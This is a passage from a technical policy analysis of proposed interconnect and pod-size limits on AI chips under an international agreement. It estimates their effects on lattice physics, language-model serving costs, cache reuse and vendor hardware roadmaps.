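Finer lattices make independent chains less useful. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (2026) explains that the number of steps between two effectively independent fields grows rapidly as the spacing shrinks, so each chain has to be longer. Gluon fields also fall into classes according to a number called the topological charge, and on a fine lattice the chain almost never moves from one class to another. *Precision renormalisation and improvement of $N_{\rm f}=3$ lattice QCD with Wilson fermions* (2026) puts the onset of this freezing at a spacing of around 0.05 femtometres, about a seventeenth of a proton's radius.

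With 50 frozen chains, the proportion of fields in each class would depend on how the physicists started the chains and not on QCD. Running more chains wouldn't correct this.

Parallel tempering can unfreeze the chain by running several copies of the lattice that differ only in the conditions along part of their boundary. The topological charge can change easily in some copies, and occasional swaps pass those changes on to the copy that physicists measure. According to *Unfreezing topology using out-of-equilibrium replica exchanges* (2026), the method has worked down to about 0.02 femtometres. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of copies, because the computer has to update all of them at every step.

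That would be a drawback on most machines, but it suits pods. Each copy could run in its own pod, and two pods could exchange boundary conditions instead of whole gluon fields, so only a few numbers would cross the link. Each copy would still have to fit in one pod and run fast enough, which limits the method to fairly small lattices.

The most ambitious plans would need more memory and computing time than a pod of 128 H100s could provide. Boyle and colleagues describe a 256³×512 lattice with a spacing of 0.04 femtometres, which would let physicists simulate the heavy bottom quark at its real mass. They want to use it to study B mesons, particles whose decays might reveal physics beyond current theory. Their preferred operator adds a fifth dimension to the lattice. With 16 layers in that dimension, a single quark field would take 13 TB, more than the pod can hold and nearly all of a rack's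 memory. The work would take an estimated 12,000 exaflop-hours, or 500 days at a sustained exaflop per second. At 2 TFLOP/s per GPU, the pod would need more than 5,000 years.

Ordinary processors could take over some of this work, as with climate models. The paper on domain wall fermions cites a quark solver that reached 102 PFLOP/s on Fugaku, about the same as 400 of these pods. At that speed, the 96³×192 simulation would take around seven weeks and the B-meson lattice about 13 years. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the solver gets much of its speed from small blocks that fit in each processor's cache, and not every operator or stage of the calculation can use them.

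## Serving large language models from small pods

A company that serves a language model runs many copies of it, and the copies don't need to exchange data, so each can have its own pod. The loss from a limit depends on whether one pod can run a copy as cheaply as a larger group of chips could, and whether the link can carry the requests and answers. Both reference pods are large enough for the open models that companies serve in 2026. A 1 Gb/s link is ample for text, but 1 Mb/s is too slow for a pod of current chips. The random routing in Lucid Computing's design may add the largest cost, because it would make coding agents and similar services many times more expensive to run.

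### How a model answers a request

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the two stages of serving a request. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. The chips keep intermediate results for every earlier token in memory, in the key-value cache, so they don't have to reprocess the prompt for each new token. A decode step reads this cache and the model's weights but does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed usually determines how long it takes.

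The chips can read the model's weights once and use them for a whole batch of requests. Large batches therefore lower the cost per token, but each user waits longer for the next token. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total throughput per GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Comparing the cost of two systems therefore only makes sense at the same speed per user.

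Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, each have 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 37 billion. Each expert layer sends a token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses.

Expert parallelism spreads a model's experts over several GPUs. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 384 experts per layer. On four GPUs, each GPU holds 96 experts and must keep reading their weights from memory. On 16 GPUs, each holds 24 and can use each expert for tokens arriving from all the other GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* explains that this relieves the memory bottleneck but requires two all-to-all transfers in every expert layer.

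### Ten megabytes inside, two bytes outside

DeepSeek-V3 represents a token as 7,168 numbers between layers. If all the chosen experts are on other GPUs, the traffic per token works out as follows:

1. The token's GPU sends 7,168 values to each of 8 experts. At 1 byte per value, that is 57 KB.
2. The experts send back results of the same length, usually at 2 bytes per value, or 115 KB.
3. The model has experts in 58 of its 61 layers, so the total is about 10 MB.

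Two transfers in each of 58 layers make 116, close to the figure of roughly 120 in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. Real traffic is somewhat lower because some of the chosen experts are on the token's own GPU or share a GPU with each other. Sending the finished token out of the pod takes only about 2 bytes, 5 million times less than the traffic inside the pod to generate it.

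At 125 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a 72-GPU rack handles 4,130 tokens per second, counting prompts and answers. That requires about 41 GB/s of expert traffic per GPU, which is under 5% of NVLink's bandwidth but more than 80% of an ordinary 400 Gb/s port's.

Splitting a copy of the model between two pods would be impractically slow, because half the expert traffic, or 5 MB per token, would cross the link between them. A 1 Gb/s link would limit each pod to 25 tokens per second, compared with nearly 300,000 for the rack at full speed. At 1 Mb/s, each pod would complete one token every 40 seconds.

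A copy therefore has to fit in one pod. Eight Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, have about 1.5 TB of fast memory. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek R1 takes up 0.34 TB and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.8 TB. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1.4 TB and leave almost no space for the cache. A 6-trillion-parameter model, the size Lucid Computing designed its rack for, needs 3 TB even at 4 bits and wouldn't quite fit on 16 GPUs. At 8 bits it needs 6 TB, which either reference pod can hold.

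### What a larger scale-up domain saves

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the public benchmark InferenceX, has measured the benefit of a larger scale-up domain. Its comparison of B200s with GB200s is the most useful here because both are Blackwell GPUs. B200s come in eight-GPU servers connected by an ordinary network, while GB200s come in 72-GPU racks. In May 2026 SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek R1 on both, with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. The costs below are per million tokens and assume $1.95 per hour for a B200 and $2.21 for a GB200.

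| Tokens per second per user | 72-GPU rack | Servers of eight | Servers' cost relative to rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.044 | $0.044 | 1.0 |
| 75 | $0.066 | $0.078 | 1.2 |
| 100 | $0.091 | $0.178 | 2.0 |
| 125 | $0.149 | $0.576 | 3.9 |
| 150 | $0.319 | $0.929 | 2.9 |
| 200 | $1.42 | $1.63 | 1.1 |
| 250 | $3.30 | $2.81 | 0.85 |

The rack's advantage is large only at middle speeds. At low speeds, batches are so large that eight GPUs already make good use of every weight they read. At very high speeds, so few requests are in progress that eight GPUs can handle them. In between, the rack could spread the experts over 32 GPUs, while the servers kept each set of experts on eight to avoid the slow network.

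Other workloads show a similar pattern. For DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit weights and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the B200 servers' cost at 2.2 times the GB200 rack's at 76 tokens per second, 3.3 times at 120 and about the same at 164. For V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the servers' cost at 1.2 times the rack's at 64 tokens per second, 3.1 times at 111 and 0.8 times at 157. For an earlier version of V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the GB200 rack's cost at 2.75 times that of B200s at 200 tokens per second.

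How much a limit costs therefore depends on the speed customers want. SemiAnalysis argues that chat and reasoning services mostly run in the range where the rack is cheaper. But Patel and colleagues found a typical speed of around 35 tokens per second in a list of companies selling access to R1, and at that speed the two systems cost about the same.

The ratios also change with software. In February 2026 Patel and colleagues reported that a GB200 produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second but had almost no advantage at 130. The table from May shows nearly the opposite. The two comparisons may have used different settings, but engineers were also improving the software for both systems every few weeks. An estimate based on a single benchmark could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three at a given speed.

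### Separating the pod from the chip

Comparing a new rack with old servers exaggerates the benefit of a large domain. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens at 54 tokens per second cost $0.082 on the rack and $0.59 on H100s, a factor of about seven. The B200 comparison at 76 tokens per second suggests that the domain accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of more than three for the newer chip. A state with a stock of H100s would face high costs per token with or without a pod limit, so an estimate of the limit's effect should exclude those costs.

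Software can distort the comparison in the same direction. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists a cost per million tokens of $0.206 for B300s in servers of eight and $0.057 for the GB200 rack. Pod size can't explain why the B300s cost about three times as much as the older B200s, which also run in servers of eight and cost $0.070 at the same speed. The B300s probably had a less efficient setup.

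The Kimi K2.5 test allows a better comparison of the chips themselves. At around 90 tokens per second per user, both the B200s and the rack kept each copy of the experts on four GPUs. Both produced about 1,500 to 1,600 tokens per second per GPU, so the chips were about equally fast. At lower speeds per user, the rack spread the experts over 8 or 16 GPUs and produced 3.1 times as many tokens per GPU as the B200s. Some of that gain came from running prefill and decode on separate GPUs, which the B200s in this test did not do.

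### Cost per token for four pod sizes

No rack or B200 setup in the R1 test used more than 44 GPUs at once. All of them would therefore fit in a rack pod, and the B200 setups would also fit in a pod of 128 chips. The tests can't rule out a gain from larger groups, but they show no sign that today's operators would lose much from either size limit.

A test by the cloud company CoreWeave suggests that a rack can serve a model without an outside network. CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips with no scale-out network attached. The rack still ran both wide expert parallelism and separate prefill and decode, according to *Vera Rubin scales up the rack*, a blog post by the networking vendor Hedgehog.

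The table estimates the cost of R1 per million tokens on Blackwell chips, with the hourly prices from May.

| Pod | Arrangement | At 45 tokens per second per user | At 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | one server | $0.10 to $0.14 | $0.60 or more |
| 16 chips | two servers | $0.05 to $0.07 | $0.60 or more |
| 72 chips | one NVLink rack | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| 128 chips | 16 servers | $0.05 | $0.58 |

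The figures for 72 and 128 chips are measurements, though the 128-chip figure assumes that a pod of that size would perform like the smaller groups of B200s. The others are rough estimates. For 8 chips at 45 tokens per second, the estimate is the rack's cost multiplied by 2.1 to 2.8, the gap for Kimi at similar speeds after adjusting for the GB200's higher price. With 16 chips, an operator could use one server for prefill and the other for decode. In the B200 tests, eight decode GPUs needed three to five prefill GPUs, so the rest of the prefill server would sometimes sit idle. At 125 tokens per second, prefill took only a tenth of the GPUs, and sharing a server between both stages would probably add little to the measured $0.58.

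A company that serves a trillion tokens a day at the slower speed would pay between $100,000 and $140,000 a day under an 8-chip limit, up from about $50,000. At 125 tokens per second, it would pay about $150,000 a day on racks and $580,000 on eight-chip servers, but the 128-chip pod limit wouldn't cause that difference. An operator who owns eight-chip servers already pays the higher price.

Whether the limit would affect an operator who owns racks depends on how the rule counts chips. A rule that counts individual chips would allow the whole rack. If the rule counted computing capacity, 128 H100s would correspond to about 51 GB200s, still more than the 44 used in the largest test. Neither count measures how the chips are connected. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token's expert can be on any GPU, so the traffic needs fast links between all pairs. Finn points out in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and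 all that* that a token may have to make about sixteen hops to reach its expert on the grid-shaped network that joins Google's TPU chips. Two pods with the same number of chips can therefore have very different serving costs.

Small pods have no disadvantage at the top speeds, which some companies now sell at a premium. SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT, a program specialised for such speeds, reached 340 tokens per second for a single user on an eight-GPU B200 server. The best previous result for the same family of models was 181 tokens per second, on a rack of newer chips. TileRT's tokens are expensive because it handles only one request at a time, but a pod limit wouldn't make them more expensive.

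### Tokens across the boundary

Scher and Thiergart based their 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) limit on Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. They scaled up a measurement of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs to a pod of 128 H100s. At 17 bits per token, the pod would take in 85 KB/s, below the limit.

A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token, so the same pod can process more tokens per second. R1's price of $0.59 per million tokens on H100s, at the $1.17 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis assumes, implies about 550 tokens per second per GPU. Prompts make up eight-ninths of the tokens in that test, so a pod of 128 GPUs would take in about 63,000 prompt tokens per second. At 2 bytes each, that is 125 KB/s, which is the limit. If better software raised throughput any further, the pod would be idle some of the time because prompts could not arrive fast enough.

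Newer chips can generate far more traffic than a 1 Mb/s link can carry. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, assume 10,000 tokens per second per GPU for R1 and 2 bytes per token, which gives 1.4 MB/s (about 11.5 Mb/s) for a group of 72. The benchmark counts prompt and answer tokens together, so the busier direction would carry between half and nearly all of this traffic. With a 1 Mb/s link, the rack could run at about 9% to 17% of its capacity, and each token would cost 6 to 12 times as much. Scher and Thiergart think compression could shrink tokens to less than one bit each, which would fit the traffic within the link. That seems optimistic for new text, though text that repeats earlier messages compresses very well.

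Generating images needs more bandwidth than processing text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype of an interconnect limit on two nodes with two A100s each. Summarising text produced about 10 KB/s of traffic between nodes, while generating one large image every two seconds produced peaks of 700 KB/s, more than five times the 1 Mb/s limit for 128-chip pods. Video needed less bandwidth than images because each clip took so long to compute. They recommend a hard limit of 1 MB/s for their setup, eight times that pod limit.

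The 30 to 60 MB/s that Lucid Computing allows for image-filled requests is at least 240 times what the 128-chip pod limit permits. The rack pod limit would allow these requests, but the appendix supporting it doesn't cover generated images. If a single two-GPU node produced the prototype's 700 KB/s, a rack working at the same rate per GPU would send 25 MB/s. A GB200 is nominally about eight times as fast as an A100, so a rack that generated only images might send 200 MB/s and reach the limit. Saving the images in a more compressed format would probably avoid this.

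Lucid Computing's input estimate also uses too high a speed for the rack. It assumes 360 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, half of a 720 PFLOP/s peak. NVIDIA does list that peak, but with a footnote that reads "With sparsity" in a reseller's copy of the table, Advanced HPC's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. A sparse rating assumes that half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip, and few large language models have such weights. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts the dense peak at 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 360 PFLOP/s for the whole rack, so the estimate assumes that the rack runs at its full dense peak.

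With the dense rating, a rack would take in at most about 225,000 prompt tokens per second instead of 450,000, and image-heavy traffic would fall to 15 to 30 MB/s. The original figure could still be right for a model with 4-bit weights, because the rack's dense speed at 4 bits is 720 PFLOP/s. The cap therefore leaves more room for serving than the appendix claims. Correcting the error also halves the estimated slowdown for covert training, from at least 350-fold to about 175-fold, because that calculation uses the same rating at 8 bits.

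### Loading the weights

A pod has to receive a model before it can serve it, and the weights are much larger than any request.

| Model | Size | At 1 Gb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | 0.34 TB | 45 minutes | 31 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 0.81 TB | 1.8 hours | 75 days |
| 6-trillion-parameter model, 8-bit | 6 TB | 13 hours | 1.5 years |

At 1 Gb/s, the delay in loading weights is mostly a nuisance. Thirteen idle hours for a rack cost about $1,800, at SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.86 per chip-hour for a large owner. The operator could avoid most of that cost by loading the new model into the 17 TB of slower memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors while the old model keeps running. The delay is harder to avoid after a power failure. Lucid Computing's example pod has 4 TB of fast storage, too little for a 6 TB model, so the rack would have to fetch its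 weights again over the slow link. One such restart a month would take up about 2% of the rack's capacity. Enough storage for one full copy would prevent this loss, but Lucid Computing wants to cap storage because extra space could also help covert training.

Slow loading also prevents an operator from switching racks between models as demand changes over the day.

At 1 Mb/s, the pod is unusable without the occasional fast connection that Scher and Thiergart suggest. At 400 Gb/s, that connection would deliver even the 6 TB model in two minutes. Loading the model also exceeded the limit in the prototype. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights first to a server that the inspectors trust, which would check them and pass them on at full speed. They also note that loading, unlike training, moves data in only one direction. Either arrangement would put little burden on the operator but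 give the inspectors extra work.

### Losing the cache

Coding agents are programs that let a model read files, run commands and revise its work over many steps. Each step sends the model the whole history of the task plus a little new text. SemiAnalysis found a median input of 140,000 tokens in real traces of such work. If the serving system kept every cache it could reuse, it would already have the results for a median of 99.2% of those tokens. A pod that still had the cache would need to process only about 1,100 new tokens.

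With at least 100 pods behind Lucid Computing's random router, an agent's next step would have at most a 1% chance of reaching the pod with its cache, so almost every step would have to process all 140,000 tokens again. The appendix's conclusion that a compliant operator shouldn't notice the cap accounts for the extra traffic but not the extra computing.

The appendix's own speeds allow a rough estimate of that cost. A rack serving a 6-trillion-parameter model can process 225,000 to 450,000 prompt tokens per second, depending on which peak rating applies, and produce about 100,000 answer tokens. For a step with 140,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

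| | Rack time per step | Cost per step | Increase without the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.2% of input in cache | 0.012 to 0.015 s | about 0.05 cents | 26 to 42 times |
| 90% of input in cache | 0.04 to 0.07 s | 0.15 to 0.27 cents | 8 to 9 times |
| No cache | 0.32 to 0.63 s | 1.2 to 2.4 cents | – |

The hit rate in the first row is a theoretical maximum, so the second row may be closer to practice. Even then, random routing would raise the cost of agents about as much as going back from a GB200 rack to H100s. The increase would be much smaller for ordinary chats with short histories. Random routing wouldn't affect the standard instructions an operator puts at the start of every conversation, because every pod would soon have them cached.

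Moving the cache to the new pod would be slower than recomputing it. DeepSeek-V3 has an unusually compact cache, with 576 values in each of 61 layers, or about 70 KB per token at 2 bytes per value. For 140,000 tokens, that is 9.8 GB, which takes 79 seconds to transfer at 1 Gb/s. The router could instead pick a pod at random for only the first request in a conversation and send later requests to the same pod. That would avoid rebuilding the cache, but it would also let a cheater keep reaching the same pod. A cost estimate for this design should cover both routing rules, because the choice between them may affect the price of a token more than the pod size does.

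The 128-chip pod limit doesn't include random routing, and under this limit keeping the cache is essential. Sending the full 140,000 tokens over a 1 Mb/s link takes more than two seconds, and the pod can receive nothing else in that time. A pod that has kept the cache needs only the 1,100 new tokens, and the link can carry more than 50 such steps per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test cache reuse in their prototype, so nobody has measured this effect under a working limit.

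### Prefill, decode and tools

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, because new prompts would otherwise keep interrupting answers in progress. The prefill group must then send the cache to the decode group. For an 8,000-token prompt to DeepSeek-V3, the cache is about 0.6 GB. Sending it between two pods would take nearly five seconds at 1 Gb/s and more than an hour at 1 Mb/s. A 1 Gb/s link could carry the cache for only about 1,800 prompt tokens per second, less than 1% of what a rack can process, so both groups would have to be in the same pod.

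Either reference pod has room for both prefill and decode, so keeping them in the same pod would have little effect on most services. It would cause more difficulty for systems in which several kinds of decode machine share one prefill group. For example, Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use TileRT for premium services, and it can take work from the same prefill servers as the normal service. Under a limit, each pod would need its own prefill GPUs, and an operator couldn't use spare ones in one pod to serve a busier pod.

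Following Lucid Computing's rule that tools must run outside the pod takes little more than some programming and a short delay, because much agent software already works this way. Combined with random routing, however, the rule adds much more computation, because every tool result comes back as a new request. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls while its history grows steadily to 140,000 tokens. With a cache, the chips process each token once, but without one they process about 3.5 million tokens, 25 times as many.

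Lucid Computing expects its rules to be much more disruptive for people who debug models interactively, install software as they go, fine-tune models or write their own low-level GPU code. A lot of academic research on language models involves such work, including research that needs only one rack. These researchers would have to do that work on machines outside the serving pods, and no estimate of cost per token includes the disruption to them.

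## Planned inference hardware against a fixed limit

One current Nvidia rack already exceeds a limit of 128 H100-equivalents. The GB200 rack has 72 GPUs that each reach 2.5 PFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 182 H100-equivalents in total, and its 2026 successor has 291 H100-equivalents. Vendors plan much larger domains by 2028. How much a limit affects companies that serve models depends on whether it counts chips or computing capacity. Because chips get faster with every generation, a cap on their number loosens over time, while a cap on capacity allows fewer of them.

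### Shipping and announced systems

| Nvidia system | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Fast memory | Link per GPU, each way | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 182 | 13.4 TB | 0.9 TB/s | shipped from 2024 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 182 | 20 TB | 0.9 TB/s | shipped from 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 291 | 20.7 TB | 1.5 TB/s | shipping since 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 72 | about 580 | about 72 TB | 1.8 TB/s, reported | announced for 2027 |
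| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber rack) | 144 | about 1,200 | about 144 TB | 1.8 TB/s, reported | announced for 2027, reportedly 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (eight racks) | 576 | about 4,700 | about 576 TB | 1.8 TB/s, reported | announced for 2027, in doubt |
| Feynman NVL1152 (eight Kyber racks) | 1,152 | – | – | – | announced for 2028 |

Nvidia's Rubin rack is 60% faster than its GB200 rack at 16-bit precision when both are rated on the same basis. Nvidia lists 288 PFLOP/s for Rubin and 360 for the GB200, but the Rubin figure is a dense rating and the GB200 figure is a sparse one, so comparing them directly makes Rubin look 20% slower.

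The Rubin Ultra speeds are estimates. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) gives the chip 100 PFLOP/s at 4-bit precision and a terabyte of memory. That is twice Rubin's 4-bit speed, so the table also doubles Rubin's 16-bit speed. The link speed comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026). Such figures can change late. In March 2026 NVIDIA listed the Rubin rack's total link bandwidth as 260 TB/s, but it now lists 216 TB/s.

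Rubin is already on sale and in use. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports nearly $20 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October and racks running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Nvidia has not shipped a rack-scale domain larger than 72 GPUs. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because one large circuit board was hard to manufacture (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*). SemiAnalysis also expected the NVL576 to arrive late or in small volumes. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the Kyber delay. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the company didn't address Kyber specifically.

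Other vendors already join far more chips, though not always in the same way:

| System | Chips | Links | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Helios | 72 | switches, 1.8 TB/s per chip each way | due in late 2026 |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | direct links to neighbouring chips | in use |
| Google TPU 8t, for training | 9,600 | direct links to neighbouring chips | announced April 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i, for inference | 1,024 active | copper groups of 32, joined optically | announced April 2026 |
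| Amazon Trainium3 | up to 144 | Amazon's own switches | launched December 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | – | Nvidia's NVLink 6 switches | announced |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | optical | in use |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | optical | announced for late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 15,488 | optical | announced for late 2027 |

The AMD and Google figures and the Trainium4 plan come from Finn. Chip counts are a poor measure of capacity across vendors. Huawei rates the CloudMatrix 384 at about 300 PFLOP/s, so its 384 chips are equivalent to roughly 300 H100s, or about 72 Rubins. A cap on the number of chips would therefore restrict Huawei's customers several times as much as Nvidia's, and China would probably object.

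### Packages and dies

The word "chip" can mean either a GPU package or a die. A package is the unit that a manufacturer mounts on a board, and it may contain several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. An H100 has one large processor die, Blackwell and Rubin have two, and Rubin Ultra has four.

In 2025 Nvidia said it would count dies in its product names from Rubin onwards, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap*. The 72-package Rubin rack became the NVL144. NVL576 meant one rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages with four dies each, though heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) already doubted that the name would last. Nvidia then went back to counting packages, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026). The Rubin rack is now the NVL72, and NVL576 means 576 packages in eight racks, with four times as much silicon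 as the original NVL576.

An agreement that named the NVL144 as its largest permitted domain could allow either 144 or 576 dies, because slides from different years use that name for domains of different sizes.

Counting dies would still understate wafer-scale processors, which are made from a whole disc of silicon without cutting it into separate dies. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* gives their typical area as 73,062 square millimetres, compared with 858 for an ordinary large die. A limit of 128 dies would allow 128 wafer-scale processors, which together have as much silicon as about 11,000 ordinary large dies.

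### Why vendors enlarge the domain

A larger domain has more memory connected by its fastest links, so it can hold a larger model or keep more long conversations in cache. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists both as benefits of the GB300's extra memory. A larger domain also speeds up each answer and, at middle speeds, cuts the cost per token.

The links have to be fast for this to work. In the SIGOPS article's tests of a small Llama model, going from one A100 to eight raised the speed from 78 to 260 tokens per second, but using 16 across two servers lowered it again. Nvidia's domains have so far stayed inside one rack because passive copper cables reach only about a metre at current NVLink speeds. Optical links reach further but use roughly five times as much energy per bit, by Finn's figures.

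Nvidia claims that the Rubin rack cuts the cost per token to a tenth of the GB200's, but says the comparison is subject to change. The closest thing to an independent check is a SemiAnalysis benchmark of long agent tasks. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that, in this benchmark, Rubin had 39% more modelled revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup, and up to 67 times the throughput per dollar at 170 tokens per second. The second ratio is probably so large because the older rack can barely reach that speed.

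All these racks have 72 GPUs, so neither comparison measures the benefit of a larger domain. Nvidia has built a 576-GPU prototype from GB200s, but no independent test of it seems to exist. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia cancelled a design joining two 72-GPU racks after cloud companies objected to its layout and the work of running it. The earlier benchmarks suggest that a cap of 72 packages would reduce performance only slightly for models like DeepSeek R1. The effect on models several times larger is unknown.

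A limit on links between racks could disrupt Nvidia's plans more than a limit on size. Its Groq LPX rack holds 256 small, very fast chips and works alongside a Rubin rack. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe one arrangement in which the GPUs handle each token's context and the LPX chips run the experts, so the token crosses between the racks in every layer. Suppose a model like DeepSeek-V3 sends each token across once per expert layer and gets one combined result back. The results alone would total 0.83 MB per token, so a 1 Gb/s link could carry only about 150 tokens per second for the whole installation. Unless the two racks counted as one pod, operators would have to do without the LPX and its promised speed.

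### What a limit of 128 allows on each generation

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin | Rubin Ultra (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 128 packages, in H100-equivalents | 128 | 324 | 518 | about 1,040 |
| Capacity of 128 dies, in H100-equivalents | 128 | 162 | 259 | about 260 |
| GPUs within 128 H100-equivalents | 128 | 50 | 31 | 15 |
| Memory of those GPUs | 10 TB | 9.3 TB | 8.9 TB | 15 TB |

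A limit of 128 packages would allow eight times as much compute by the time Rubin Ultra arrives. A limit of one rack would be no better, because Nvidia also offers a rack design that holds up to 256 Rubin GPUs, or more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, in eight-GPU servers joined by Ethernet.

A limit of 128 H100-equivalents would cut the number of GPUs in the pod from 50 to 15, but memory per GPU grows too, so the pod could hold about as large a model as before.

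The numerical precision used for the count matters almost as much as the unit. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but a Rubin is more than four times as fast. A Rubin rack therefore equals about 640 H100s at 8 bits, compared with 291 at 16 bits, and the same limit would allow only 14 Rubin GPUs. Developers can train at 8 bits, so a definition based on 16 bits understates what new hardware could do in a breakout.

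Physicists and engineers who need 64-bit precision would lose more than companies serving models. A pod of 128 H100s reaches about 4.4 PFLOP/s at 64 bits. The limit would permit 50 GB200s, which reach 2.0 PFLOP/s, 31 Rubins, which reach 1.0, or 50 GB300s, which reach 0.07. The GB300 is so much slower because Nvidia removed much of its 64-bit circuitry to make room for AI arithmetic, as SemiAnalysis explains. Codes limited by memory speed would be fine, since the 31 Rubins can read memory faster than the 128 H100s. Nvidia has announced a Rubin chip for scientific simulation, due in 2028, but Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia hasn't said whether the chip will be stronger at 64 bits.

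The registration threshold has a similar problem. Four Rubin GPUs come to 16.2 H100-equivalents, just over the threshold of 16. Nvidia sells a four-GPU module for scientific servers, so a university with one such server would have to register it. Two Rubin Ultra GPUs would be enough to cross the threshold.

### Fixed, hardware-indexed and model-indexed limits

The next table shows how larger pods affect breakout. The middle column gives the number of pods a violator would have to connect to reach 32,000 H100-equivalents. The last column gives the time one pod with no outside link would need to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do in their cost estimates. The Rubin Ultra times use the 8-bit speed that Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025.

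| Pod | Pods to join | Time for one pod to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 250 | 91 days |
| GB200 rack | 176 | 64 days |
| Rubin rack | 110 | 18 days |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | about 28 | about 5 days |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | about 7 | about 1 day |

A fixed limit in H100-equivalents would keep the middle column near 250 whatever the vendors build. It would hurt buyers of large racks, who could split a GB200 rack into two pods of 36 GPUs or a Rubin rack into three of 24, each with about 7 TB of memory. A 6-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would leave under 1 TB of that for the cache, which is tight for coding agents. At 4 bits, more than half the memory would stay free. New buyers could also choose eight-GPU Rubin servers, which Nvidia still sells, and join three of them within the limit, but small scale-up domains have a higher cost per token at middle speeds.

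A limit indexed to hardware, such as one standard scale-up domain of the current generation, would put almost no burden on companies serving models, but it would weaken the agreement. By the NVL576, a violator would need to join seven pods instead of 250, and any single pod could carry out a prohibited training run in about a day. Vendors would also effectively set the limit. A cap on packages has the same fault in a milder form, because it would unintentionally allow more computing power as packages improve.

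The third option is to index the limit to the largest model the agreement permits. That model stops growing during a halt, so the limit stays fixed too. At 8 bits, the 6-trillion-parameter model takes up 12 TB, with as much memory allowed for the cache as for the weights. Holding it requires 65 GB200s (164 H100-equivalents), 42 Rubins (170) or 12 Rubin Ultras (about 97). Computing capacity barely rises, although the 42 Rubins could still reach 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits in about a month.

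This rule would mostly burden services with very long contexts, which need more cache than it allows. It could also burden others if each facility's pods had to be sized for the model it runs, as Lucid Computing proposes. DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits would then be limited to pods of about four GB200s, and even eight-chip pods at least double its cost per token at ordinary speeds. Sizing every pod for the largest permitted model would avoid this increase. The rule would also have to specify the number format, since storing weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they need.

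For serving, the model-indexed rule looks like the best of the three, provided it also has a ceiling on 8-bit computing capacity. It doesn't reflect what scientists need, though, because the memory required for a language model's weights can't be used to estimate the memory required for a climate grid.

### Racks already installed

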